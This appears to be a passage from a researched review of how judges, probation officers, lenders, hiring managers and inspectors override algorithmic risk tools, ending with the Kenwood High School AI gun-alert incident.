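The stronger and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information the tool didn't have. For each group, the researchers built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the facts the tool used. The two models would have performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than their model. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else they considered made their decisions worse.

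The defendant's demeanour probably had little to do with these decisions to detain. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which typically lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link from jail. The report included facts that the tool did not use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. In about 10% of cases, it also included a pretrial officer's warnings about, for example, a threat to a victim or signs of mental illness.

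Weaker judges were less likely than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more likely to release people whose report contained an officer's warning, which did predict misconduct. Both errors come from misjudging how strongly a piece of information predicts misconduct.

Weaker judges were also about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. Release then depends partly on whether the defendant can pay, so a risky person with savings may go free while a safe person without them stays in jail. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim. Consistent with this pattern, they reported in a survey that they gave more weight to defendants' health and finances and less to race.

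The stronger judges may also have done better because they set release conditions, such as supervision or treatment, that prevented misconduct. The measure treats each defendant's behaviour as fixed, so a judge who chose helpful conditions would appear to be good at predicting risk. If part of the stronger judges' advantage came from these conditions, letting them overrule more of the tool's release recommendations would not reproduce that part.

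Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish the two groups of judges. Only past police work did, with former officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. With so few judges and several characteristics tested, this result could easily be a coincidence.

### After someone else's violent rearrest

Angelova and colleagues also examined how judges reacted to news unrelated to the defendant before them. Occasionally, a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free before trial. A different judge had usually ordered the release, so the case gave the judge almost no information about their own decisions, and even less about the next defendant.

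Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate rose by 0.2 points, a change indistinguishable from zero. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, the weaker judges' release rate was lowest two shifts after the event, when it was down about 12 points. The release rate across all judges was back to normal by the fourth shift.

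Most of the people affected had passed the screening. Adverse overrides rose by 5.2 percentage points, a large increase given that judges normally override 12% of passes. The release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 points. For white defendants it fell by less than one point, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers attribute the reaction to the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge something as more likely when an example comes easily to mind. Fear of blame could produce the same behaviour without raising the judge's estimate of the odds, by raising M, how bad a miss feels to the judge.

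In either case, nothing about the next defendant had changed, so a judge who would have released them a day earlier had no new reason to detain them. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed after the event, but the margin of error was about five points, too wide to show whether the extra detentions prevented any misconduct. The difference between the stronger and weaker judges is also uncertain, because the two groups' margins of error overlap.

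### Testing the assumptions

All these comparisons with the tool depend on straight lines used to estimate missing outcomes. The estimates can be wrong if the relationship is curved, particularly if no judge releases nearly everyone. In this city, at least one judge usually released everyone with a low score, so the lines did not have to extend far beyond the data.

Angelova and colleagues also tried a more cautious method. They extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, then considered the best and worst possible outcomes for the remaining people. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. Using curves instead of straight lines gave similar results. The tool's advantage does not appear to depend on one way of filling in the missing outcomes.

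Judges might also have had goals other than keeping misconduct low. This is less of a problem in this city because the law lets judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of a missed court date or a new offence, and the tool predicts both. It would be more of a problem in New York, where the tool predicts only attendance, or at sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and mercy.

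A judge could still accept many missed hearings to prevent a few assaults. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new crimes and violent crimes, and got similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool.

The weaker judges also don't seem to have sacrificed accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of all judges produced smaller racial gaps than the tool among people equally likely to commit misconduct, but judges who were more accurate than the tool also tended to be fairer. The researchers then compared judges with the tool within groups of defendants of the same race, age group, education or severity of charge, in case judges favoured some groups for reasons unrelated to risk. At least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in every group.

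These tests cannot detect harm that leads to neither a missed hearing nor an arrest. A defendant who frightens a witness into silence may never be charged, and the records will show a successful release. Pretrial officers noted a possible threat to the community in nearly 8% of cases, so judges considered this kind of harm in at least some of them. If judges were good at preventing it, the study underestimates their skill.

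### Strict and lenient judges compared

Angelova and colleagues hold each judge's release rate fixed, so their measure does not show whether the stricter judges should have released more people. Courts elsewhere provide some evidence on this, of varying strength.

Copp, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *Pretrial risk assessment instruments in practice*, studied a large county in the southeastern United States that had adopted a risk assessment tool. They found little evidence that detention became shorter or that judges used release without money bail more often. Judges often imposed harsher conditions than the tool recommended, frequently financial ones, and did so particularly for Black and Latino defendants.

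Copp and colleagues also linked judges' discretion to higher rates of pretrial failure. The harsher conditions may have led to more failures, for instance because people who had to find bail money lost jobs or housing while they waited in jail. Or judges may have been harsher towards people who were riskier than their scores suggested and would have failed more often under any conditions. The first explanation would count against the overrides and the second in their favour, but the link is consistent with both.

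Comparing judges avoids some of this difficulty. Judges in the same system can differ greatly in how closely they follow a tool, as the American Constitution Society (2018) reported of two states where tools had little effect on incarceration overall. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) used such differences to examine the effects of releasing more people. Of the judges studied, 15% followed fewer than 40% of the tool's release recommendations, while 22% followed more than 70%.

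The judges who most often followed these recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who least often followed them. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups. This comparison includes everyone assigned to a judge, jailed or released, so it does not require estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. If the stricter judges had mostly been detaining people who would otherwise have reoffended, their defendants should have had a lower recidivism rate.

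This reasoning works only if strict and lenient judges had similar defendants. Otherwise, a strict judge with a riskier caseload might have prevented many crimes and still had the same recidivism rate as a lenient one. The result could mean that the additional people lenient judges released rarely reoffended, or that detention prevented some crimes before trial but led to as many afterwards. Either explanation would weaken the case for the stricter judges' overrides.

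Anwar and colleagues found that judges who departed from the tool often did so because, much like the judges in New York, they penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than it did. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more often. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped predict how often they followed the tool, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with anything they observed about the judges.

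They conclude that if the strictest judges, who reject most release recommendations, followed more of them, more people could go free with no effect on public safety. But a judge who already follows nearly all the recommendations may be overriding only the most worrying ones, and comparing lenient judges with strict ones cannot show whether those few overrides are mistakes.

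## Records of probation offices, lenders, employers and inspectors

Probation records largely avoid the missing outcomes that complicate bail research. A probation officer who overrides a tool usually just supervises someone more closely, so the person stays in the community and the records show whether police arrest them again. But closer supervision may itself change the person's behavior.

### Overrides in federal probation

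US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which scores people from 0 to 18 based on 15 facts about their criminal record, work and education, drug and alcohol use, social networks and attitudes. Each score corresponds to one of four supervision levels: low, low/moderate, moderate or high. Officers can choose a different level if a supervisor approves, although under federal policy this should be relatively rare.

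*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people whom officers first assessed between 2012 and 2017, and tracked new arrests for two years after each assessment. Officers overrode the tool in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of those overrides raised the person's risk level. Officers moved about 16% of the people the tool rated low-risk to a higher level, while the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied detained 12% of the people who passed. Probation officers have some reason to override more readily than judges, because needless supervision harms a person much less than needless jail time.

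Some of these overrides followed a federal policy that let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence, and of people who were persistently violent, had a severe mental illness or had a long criminal record at a young age. Officers had to justify all other overrides, called discretionary overrides, in writing. Cohen and colleagues measured how well the original and the new levels predicted new arrests among the people whose level officers changed.

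| Type of override | People | AUC of the tool's level | AUC of the officer's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex-offence policy accounts for most of the overall fall. It sent 93% of the people it affected to the highest level, including 90% of those the tool had rated low-risk. With nearly everyone at the same level, the levels could hardly rank people by risk, so an AUC close to chance was almost inevitable. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well officers judge individuals.

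The tool ranked people convicted of sex offences about as well as it ranked the people with discretionary overrides, although the policy was based partly on a belief that a general tool might not work for them. Of those convicted of sex offences, 13.6% had a new arrest, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample. However, these figures cover arrests for any felony or misdemeanour, and an officer might accept a great deal of needless supervision to prevent one sexual assault. The federal system has since changed the policy, and officers must now complete a background investigation before they assign a level.

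Discretionary overrides are better evidence about officers' judgement. Cohen and colleagues classified the written reasons for 11,502 of them. Officers cited drug and alcohol problems in 25%, mental health in 14%, and failure to comply with supervision and a history of violence in 12% each. More than half of the reasons were things the tool already scored, which means many officers counted the same facts twice. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these officers thought the tool gave those facts too little weight.

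Officers also gave reasons unrelated to risk. In 9% of the classified cases, the officer mentioned that the person had to wear a location monitor, which means more work for the officer regardless of the person's risk. Counting these overrides as predictions makes officers look worse at predicting than they are.

### Whether closer supervision explains the result

AUC is also limited here because it compares people with overrides only with one another. If officers had picked exactly the right people and raised each by one level, the order within the group, and therefore the AUC, would have stayed much the same. Comparing these people with others whom officers left at the tool's level is more informative.

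Cohen and colleagues matched the two groups on score, age, sex, race and district. The second column below gives approximate arrest rates calculated from their regression for discretionary overrides. The rates are given as ranges because the published figures are rounded.

| Level | New arrests among matched people without an override | Among people the tool placed here before a discretionary override | Among people placed here by a discretionary override |
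|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6–7% | 7.4% | 9.7% |
| Low/moderate | 16–18% | 20.6% | 7.6% |
| Moderate | 25–28% | 29.3% | 18.1% |
| High | 36–39% | Too few people | 21.7% |

People with overrides had slightly more new arrests than others the tool had placed at the same level. The officers' choices therefore contained some information, equivalent to a likelihood ratio between 1.1 and 1.3. Moving someone from low to low/moderate would require a ratio of about 3.

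An officer could object that the closer supervision kept these people out of trouble. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall arrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels. This does not settle whether supervision prevented arrests, because both rates cover the same people and had to be equal.

The last column of the table is better evidence, because someone whom an officer moves up to low/moderate should get about the same supervision as someone whom the tool placed there. If the two groups were equally risky, their arrest rates should be similar, but the rate was 7.6% for people moved up by officers and 16–18% for those placed there by the tool. Closer supervision could explain the difference only if it worked much better for people with overrides, or if officers watched them more closely than their new level required. The officers therefore seem to have overestimated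 the risk.

The officers may still have been right that these people were somewhat riskier than the tool's level implied. Extra supervision could have prevented some arrests, which would hide part of the risk they saw. It could also have led to more arrests by exposing more offences. An earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016), found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at their original risk level, according to Cohen and colleagues.

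### Parole in Georgia

The state of Georgia uses a score from 1 to 10 to recommend standard, high or specialised supervision for people on parole. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores lay next to a threshold between two levels. Officers followed the recommendation for 6,157 of them, raised the level for 1,254 and lowered it for 941.

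People were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years if officers raised their level than if officers followed the tool. The estimate depends on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. Lowering the level made no significant difference.

Assamidanov and Powell conclude that stricter overrides reduce reoffending. They say that Georgia assigns parole officers at random, but the officers still choose whose results to override, so the comparison may reflect those choices. They argue that officers pick people who are more likely to reoffend, which would make the true benefit larger than estimated.

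The records support this only in part. People whose level officers raised averaged 1.3 past arrests for violence, compared with 0.9 for those for whom officers followed the tool. But they had fewer arrests for drug offenses (1.3 compared with 1.9) and property offenses (1.9 compared with 2.2), and were about a year older. Officers may have picked people they feared would be violent but who were less likely to be arrested for anything else. Adjusting for criminal history reduced the estimated benefit from 8 points to 6, so at least some of the difference probably comes from whom the officers chose.

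The results for lenient overrides are hard to reconcile with a large benefit from supervision. If closer supervision prevents arrests, lighter supervision should lead to more, unless officers are good at choosing whom to trust. Comparing everyone assigned to strict officers with everyone assigned to lenient ones, as Anwar and colleagues did with judges, would make better use of the random assignment.

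Even at face value, the Georgia estimate implies that the arrest rate fell by only about a tenth, from 62%. If the federal officers' extra supervision had a similar effect, the low-risk people they moved up would have had an arrest rate of 8% or 9% without it, which is still about half the rate at the low/moderate level.

### When overrides are rare or lenient

Cohen and colleagues also review earlier studies from Canada and Ohio, none of which found that overrides improved prediction. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied about 26,000 Canadian adults and found overrides for 35% of those convicted of sex crimes and 15% of the others. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found overrides for 74% of young Canadians with sex offences and 42% of those with other offences, always to a higher risk level. In both studies, the overrides made predictions less accurate. Overrides this common are more likely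 to reflect a general policy of caution than a search for unusual facts that the tool missed.

Overrides did not improve predictions where they were rarer, either. In Ohio, McCafferty (2015) found overrides in 7% of 11,008 youth cases. The adjusted levels predicted reoffending slightly less well than the original ones, though the difference could have been due to chance. Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 people in Canada on probation or recently released from custody. Officers overrode the tool in only 237 cases, and lowered the risk level in 144 of them. The AUC for these people also fell.

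That result suggests that excessive caution is not the only reason overrides fail. But the objection about supervision also applies to lenient overrides. If supervision is effective, raising someone's level may prevent an arrest and lowering it may allow one, so good overrides in either direction would look mistaken. The group of 237 people is also small.

Cohen and colleagues do not recommend banning overrides. Officers who cannot override a tool might alter the scores they enter or supervise people more closely than the assigned level requires. Either would be harder to detect than a recorded override.

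### Mortgages that the software accepts

Most US mortgage applications go through automated underwriting software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration, government-backed bodies that buy or insure home loans. The software estimates the risk of default from facts such as credit history, debts, savings and the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and checks whether the loan meets the programme's rules. The lender's underwriting department makes the final decision.

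*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) covers nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Screening software accepted about 94% of them, and lenders refused 6.9% of those (about 578,000). Lenders also approved about 40% of the applications that the software had not accepted (about 227,000). Adverse overrides therefore outnumbered lenient ones by about five to two.

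Many of these refusals may have had much stronger grounds than a hunch. The software relies on the information entered at the start, which the lender then checks. The lender may be unable to confirm the applicant's income, or an appraiser may value the home at less than expected. An underwriter who refuses the loan for such a reason is correcting an input, as the judge did with Jonathan Mercedes's pending charge, and the software might also have refused it given the right figures.

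Other refusals come from overlays, the industry's term for standards that lenders add to the software's, such as a requirement for more cash savings. An overlay is a fixed policy and involves no judgement about the individual. Bhutta and colleagues do not separate failed checks from overlays among the 578,000 refusals, so the 6.9% does not show how often underwriters refused a loan because they distrusted the software.

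Overlays seem to reduce defaults. Bhutta and colleagues compared 48 lenders using records of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration or guaranteed for military families. At stricter lenders, fewer borrowers fell at least 60 days behind within a year. The relationship was weaker but persisted among borrowers with similar credit scores, debts and loan sizes relative to the home's value, which suggests that strict lenders were detecting risks not reflected in these figures.

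A lower default rate does not prove that the refusals were worthwhile, because many of the refused applicants might have repaid. Although the government bears most of the losses on these loans, Bhutta and colleagues suggest that lenders still fear lawsuits or having to buy back a loan that goes bad. A lender with these fears has a reason to refuse an applicant who passed the automated screening, even when the risk to everyone affected is small enough to accept.

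### Racial gaps in mortgage refusals

Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. The software, which cannot use race or neighbourhood, did not accept 14% and 5%, so the gap would still have been about nine percentage points without overrides. Adjusting for the software's recommendation roughly halved the gap in lenders' refusals, to 4.3 points. Adjusting also for credit score, debts, income, loan size, county and lender reduced it to 2.0 points.

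The next table covers only applications that the software accepted, where every refusal was an adverse override.

| Applicants | Extra refusals compared with white applicants, before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Hispanic | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| Asian | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

Bhutta and colleagues think discrimination does not explain all of the remaining gaps, because the data omit some facts that lenders see, such as cash savings. Even the race-blind software was 1.5 percentage points less likely to accept Black applicants than white applicants who looked the same in the data, so it must have been responding to something the researchers could not observe.

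They also compared the 100 largest lenders, measuring each lender's strictness by how readily it refused white applicants. The strictest lenders tended to have the largest unexplained gaps, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. Strict standards on savings or paperwork would produce this pattern if they fell more heavily on minority applicants. A lender can therefore widen a racial gap by applying the same overlay to everyone.

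The unexplained gap for Black applicants was about two points larger at online lenders than at other lenders. If personal prejudice were the main cause, one might expect a smaller gap at online lenders, because their staff do not meet applicants.

The reasons lenders gave for refusals are more compatible with unequal treatment. For all three groups, incomplete applications and failed checks accounted for a substantial share of the unexplained gap. Whether an application is complete depends partly on how much help the lender gives. In a survey of people who had obtained mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to say they had redone paperwork because of processing delays. A missing document can be a good reason to refuse a loan, but it may be missing because the lender provided poor service.

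### What local loan officers know

The best case for discretion in lending comes from what economists call soft information, knowledge that does not fit easily into a form. For instance, if a major local employer prefers contractors to salaried staff, a local loan officer would recognise a contractor's income as steady, while someone in a distant office might see it as risky.

Jiang, Lee and Maingi (2026), in *Credit Without Proximity*, linked mortgage applications to the location of the loan officer who handled them and to how the loans turned out. Officers in the borrower's own county refused 3.6% of purchase applications and more distant officers refused 5.6%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research, *Why Lenders Needlessly Deny Tens of Thousands of Mortgage Applications*. For refinancing, the figures were 11.5% and 16.5%. Defaults on loans from local officers were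 similar or slightly lower.

Differences between the applications explain some of this gap. The researchers estimate that working with a local officer raised the approval rate by 0.64 percentage points for purchases and 2.86 points for refinancing. They also estimate that up to 15% of subprime borrowers who want to refinance look too risky on paper but would be good customers. Local officers avoided about half of these mistaken refusals.

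A local officer, unlike the weaker bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, may know something about the applicant's job or street that bears on the risk.

The research compares local officers with distant ones, not with the software, so it does not directly measure overrides. Bhutta and colleagues point out that loan officers do not usually make the final decision. The officers' knowledge may help partly because they know which documents will satisfy the underwriter. Most of the benefit came from approving people who looked risky, so the research supports lenient overrides much more than adverse ones. For adverse overrides, it mainly suggests that an official who refuses an applicant over an unusual detail may be reacting to something a local would find ordinary.

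### Hiring managers and restaurant inspectors

In hiring, overruling a test often means choosing an applicant who did worse on it over one who did better. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. On average, managers who more often hired against the test's advice ended up with workers who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. Some of their exceptions may still have been good ones.

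Inspections have an advantage over detentions as evidence, because an inspector who suspects a restaurant of violations and visits it finds out whether the suspicion was right.

In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues evaluated a pilot in a city department that normally let inspectors decide which restaurants to visit. Inspectors received lists that mixed their own top choices with those of two algorithms, in random order. One algorithm averaged each restaurant's past violations, while the other used a more complex model that also drew on Yelp data. The algorithms' choices had over 50% more violations than the inspectors' choices, and the simple average did nearly as well as the complex model.

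Inspectors were only half as likely to visit the restaurants the algorithms chose as the ones they chose themselves, which wasted much of this advantage. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that the inspectors' choices served other goals, such as shortening journeys, catching up on overdue inspections or finding more serious violations. Dislike of algorithms is an unlikely explanation because the department had not told inspectors that algorithms produced the recommendations. The researchers found some evidence that inspectors rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own ideas about which restaurants are likely to break the rules.

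Skipping a recommended restaurant is a lenient override, so the pilot is only indirect evidence about officials who reject a passing result. But inspectors can visit a limited number of restaurants, and skipping one frees time for another that the algorithms ranked lower. Officials with limited attention who follow a weak signal against one person or business can overlook a stronger signal about another.

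## What decision-makers say, and what incident reports show

Records of decisions show how often officials reject a tool's advice, but little about why. Goh and colleagues could not even tell whether New York judges had looked at the recommendation. To learn more, researchers have to ask the officials and assess how reliable their answers are.

### Who the researchers asked

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts across the United States, or 44% of the judges assigned to pretrial hearings there. Esthappan also spoke to 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

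DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, in *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), interviewed judges in three cities that adopted the PSA early. The article does not give the number of judges, so "some judges" in its findings could refer to a few or many.

The "override" in the article's title refers to judges overriding their own intuition, not the tool. The intuitive-override model comes from earlier experiments with trial judges by Guthrie and colleagues. In this model, judges usually make a quick, intuitive decision, and should then deliberate more slowly to check it and override it if necessary. DeMichele and colleagues thought a risk score might prompt judges to make that check, but they did not test the idea.

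Their interviews give little sign that it works this way. The judges who liked the PSA most tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already made. One praised it as a help to colleagues who lacked the confidence "to go deeper" but saw no need to rely on it himself. A judge like this will agree with many of the tool's recommendations without being influenced by them, much as the Dane County judge often agreed with recommendations that researchers had withheld.

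For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people, mostly the pretrial staff who calculate the scores and pass them to the court. The first 26 were supervisors and analysts in 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the same tool and pretrial officers can override its recommendation before a judge sees the case.

### Missing context

Judges often say they override a tool because it leaves out something important. Those who spoke to DeMichele and colleagues mentioned mental illness, drug use, housing and ties to the community. Several said that in domestic violence cases they wanted to see the victim's statement and the police report before accepting a recommendation. A frightened victim may well know something that a score based on criminal records does not reflect.

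Judges also cite context that the score misses as a reason to release people. One judge objected that people repeatedly arrested for public nuisance score as very high risk because they miss court so often, and she was inclined to override recommendations against releasing them. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described ignoring a high score for a 62-year-old man caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the man's long criminal history had produced the score.

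However, the designers may have left a fact out on purpose. Another judge pointed out that before the PSA, her court had considered where people worked and their ties to the community, which made release less likely for people who were poor, unemployed or homeless. A judge who brings housing back in as "context" restores that disadvantage, and may not predict any better, just as extra facts did not help the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study.

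### The seriousness of the charge

Judge Garcia told Esthappan that scores underestimate risk when they ignore weapons, and that she worried especially about guns with extended magazines, which hold extra ammunition. Some months later, Esthappan watched her hear the case of a defendant charged with felony battery involving such a gun. The public defender was arguing for release based on a low risk score when the judge interrupted to order detention, saying that the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

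Her decision could be reasonable even if the score was accurate. An extended magazine may not make another offence more likely, but it could make one much deadlier. That raises M, the harm from a miss, so lower odds of another offence could justify detention. Garcia instead said that the tool underestimated the risk. A validation study could test that claim if she meant the probability of another offence, but not if she meant the harm it would do.

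A judge interviewed by DeMichele and colleagues described being swayed by a serious charge but doubted that it was a good guide. The judge found it hard to accept releasing someone accused of burglary, even when data from a million cases indicated that the person would not be charged with burglary again.

Judge Miller, another of Esthappan's interviewees, advised following the tool for anyone the judge was going to release without bail anyway, because the data would be more accurate than the judge's gut. Otherwise, Miller thought judges should stay close to the recommendation but sometimes depart from it when it did not match what they saw. Under the first part of this advice, judges defer to a pass mainly when it would not change their decision.

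### Distrust of the tool

Some judges doubted that facts that predict misconduct in one place would predict it in another, and asked for the PSA to be tested on local data. This is a sound objection. Judge Williams objected instead that the tool in her county relied partly on interviews with defendants, whose answers might be wrong, and that the court did not always have a full criminal record.

*Ghosting the Machine*, a study of resistance to a recidivism tool, drew on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in one state. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges routinely ignored the tool's recommendations and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". Some of the officials did not know that their courts were supposed to be using it. If their decisions differed from the tool's advice, they would look like overrides in the records, even though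 the officials had never considered the advice.

Decision-makers' trust in a tool may depend on their relationship with the people who operate it. In one of the four counties Esthappan studied, judges hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared the scores, and they were more sceptical of the tool than judges in counties with closer relationships.

Sceptical judges still relied on scores when they were busy. Most hearings in the four courts lasted about five minutes. Judge Brown said that when he saw a high score, he looked for the reasons behind it to decide whether he agreed. But he also said the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. Laboratory participants were most likely to miss a tool's errors under these conditions. The same judge may therefore override a tool less often when busy.

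Few judges seem to have good evidence of how accurate they or their tools are. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that judges are right about 50% of the time, the tool about 60%, and the two together about 80%. The results from Dane County are much less encouraging than that 80% estimate.

### Fear of blame

Many of the judges in Esthappan's study worried that someone they released would hurt somebody. In one county, judges talked about a rule named after the local newspaper. One of them defined it as not wanting to appear in tomorrow's paper for today's decision. They described no comparable scrutiny of needless detentions.

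Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited a score to justify a decision that a victim opposed, such as not locking up the accused. His first-hand account supports Albright's view that a recommendation shields judges from blame.

Fear of blame also affects recommendations before they reach a judge. One Virginia pretrial officer told Riley that people charged with sexual offences against children usually have no criminal record, which tends to produce a low score. The officer still never recommended bond for them because of "the optics of the charge". A second officer recommended against bond for anyone charged with rape, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency if the person committed another rape. This officer preferred to override the computer and leave the judge to reverse the recommendation if the judge disagreed.

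A judge in such a case receives a recommendation against release that does not reflect anyone's view of the individual. If the judge treats it as an expert opinion, the person may stay in jail even though no one has weighed the risk. One agency protected itself more openly by printing a disclaimer on every report, saying that software had generated the recommendation and that the recommendation did not represent the views of staff. The agency added the disclaimer after prosecutors made officers feel personally responsible for recommendations to release.

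Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. The interviews support the claim that judges are selective, but are less clear on whether they favor punishment. Hall used a score to be lenient, and Garcia rejected a high score as well as a low one. Counting how often judges use scores each way would require transcripts of many hearings, which Esthappan recommends as a next step.

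### Overrides that leave no trace

Virginia asks pretrial officers to justify each override in writing and to override no more than 15% of recommendations. Riley found that officers could also get the result they wanted without recording an override, by adding a note about aggravating circumstances. In one place with no formal override policy, supervisors wrote a narrative about the defendant for the judge to read alongside the score.

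Officers could also change the score. Officers using Virginia's tool record whether a defendant has a job and a history of drug abuse, and both answers leave room for interpretation. In one agency, an officer counted anyone who worked 20 hours a week as employed, while a colleague required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Another officer described trying different answers in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate.

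Cohen and colleagues feared that a ban on overrides would lead officers to alter scores, but Riley's interviews suggest that some do so even where overrides are allowed. This is a problem for every study that compares decisions with recorded scores, because officers may have changed some flags to passes and some passes to flags. An officer who changes an input to match a hunch also makes the tool and the human appear to agree. Tools that use only criminal records, such as the PSA, are less vulnerable to this, although somebody still has to decide which offences count as violent.

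Workers in other public services resist tools for their own reasons. Riley cites research on child-protection workers who had no guidance for cases where a tool's result contradicted their own assessment. Police officers have ignored predictions of where crime would occur, and some have interfered with their patrol cars' antennas to stop managers from listening to them. Esthappan cites a study of judges who saw risk scores as a way to monitor them and make their work less skilled. Making a tool more accurate would do little to address objections to being monitored.

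### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

At most of the hearings Esthappan watched, judges began by stating that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions. When they departed from a score, they habitually said "despite the risk score" and added a brief moral comment on the case. These stock phrases reveal little about what persuaded the judges, because they have to justify their decisions on grounds the law accepts, and fear of a bad headline is not one of them.

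Officials may also be wrong about what led them to a decision, like the pilots who "remembered" cues that were never there. A judge who decides on intuition and then looks for supporting facts may believe that the facts came first.

Comparing what officials say with what they do can expose some of these errors. Pretrial officers and judges often say that tools omit important facts, but many of the written reasons Cohen and colleagues classified were facts the tool had already scored. In a 2019 national survey cited by Esthappan, 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched a tool's recommendations. If those judges resembled New York's, a judge who heard mainly minor cases could truthfully answer "often" while rejecting most recommendations for release in violent felony cases.

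Some influences on a decision are unlikely to come up in an interview. One judge told DeMichele and colleagues that racial disparities were not a concern in pretrial release and that he had never thought about the matter. If race affected his decisions, he would not have named it as a reason.

Answers that reflect badly on the speaker deserve more weight. An officer has little to gain by admitting to a researcher that "optics" decided a recommendation, or that they had experimented with a defendant's answers. A judge who cites public safety is giving the expected answer, whether or not it is true. Interviews are therefore more likely to understate the fear of blame than exaggerate it. They may also understate hostility to risk assessment tools, because DeMichele and colleagues chose early adopters and Riley's first interviews targeted places that had promoted risk assessment as a way to reduce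 the number of people in jail.

### A cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

After a serious incident, investigators can check people's accounts against logs and video. A single case can show how an error happened and which safeguard failed, but not how often such errors happen.

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with a bag of crisps, waiting for a ride home after football practice. The school's cameras fed into Omnilert, an AI system that scans video for guns. Its alerts go first to trained safety staff, who either cancel them or validate them and call the police. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for information.

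Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a member of the county police had reviewed the image and cancelled the alert. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

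Allen later said that about eight police cars came and officers pointed guns at him, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The police handcuffed and searched him and found no gun. They then looked at the image that had triggered the alert, and several thought it looked more like a bag than a weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

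The principal did not know that reviewers had cleared the alert, so this was not a deliberate override. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that the principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image, The Baltimore Banner reported. Someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the cancellation, which arrived as a separate text. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach safety staff and learning from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

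The message also lost its uncertainty as people passed it on. It began as software's guess about an image, and three people had examined the image and dismissed the guess. By the time officers responded, the message had become a report of a person with a weapon. The officers who later judged the image themselves had better evidence than the report that sent them there.

The school superintendent said the programme had worked as intended by issuing an alert for humans to review. That is true of the first three minutes, but a cancellation protects nobody if people who can call the police see the alert and miss the cancellation. The Inspector General recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

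The same investigation found no bias in the alert, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider race or gender. Allen is Black, and some of his relatives still suspect that race played a part. A tool that does not consider race can still make errors more often for some groups, so a comparison of false alerts by race would be better evidence. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. The software's design is no evidence on that question, because it concerns a human decision.

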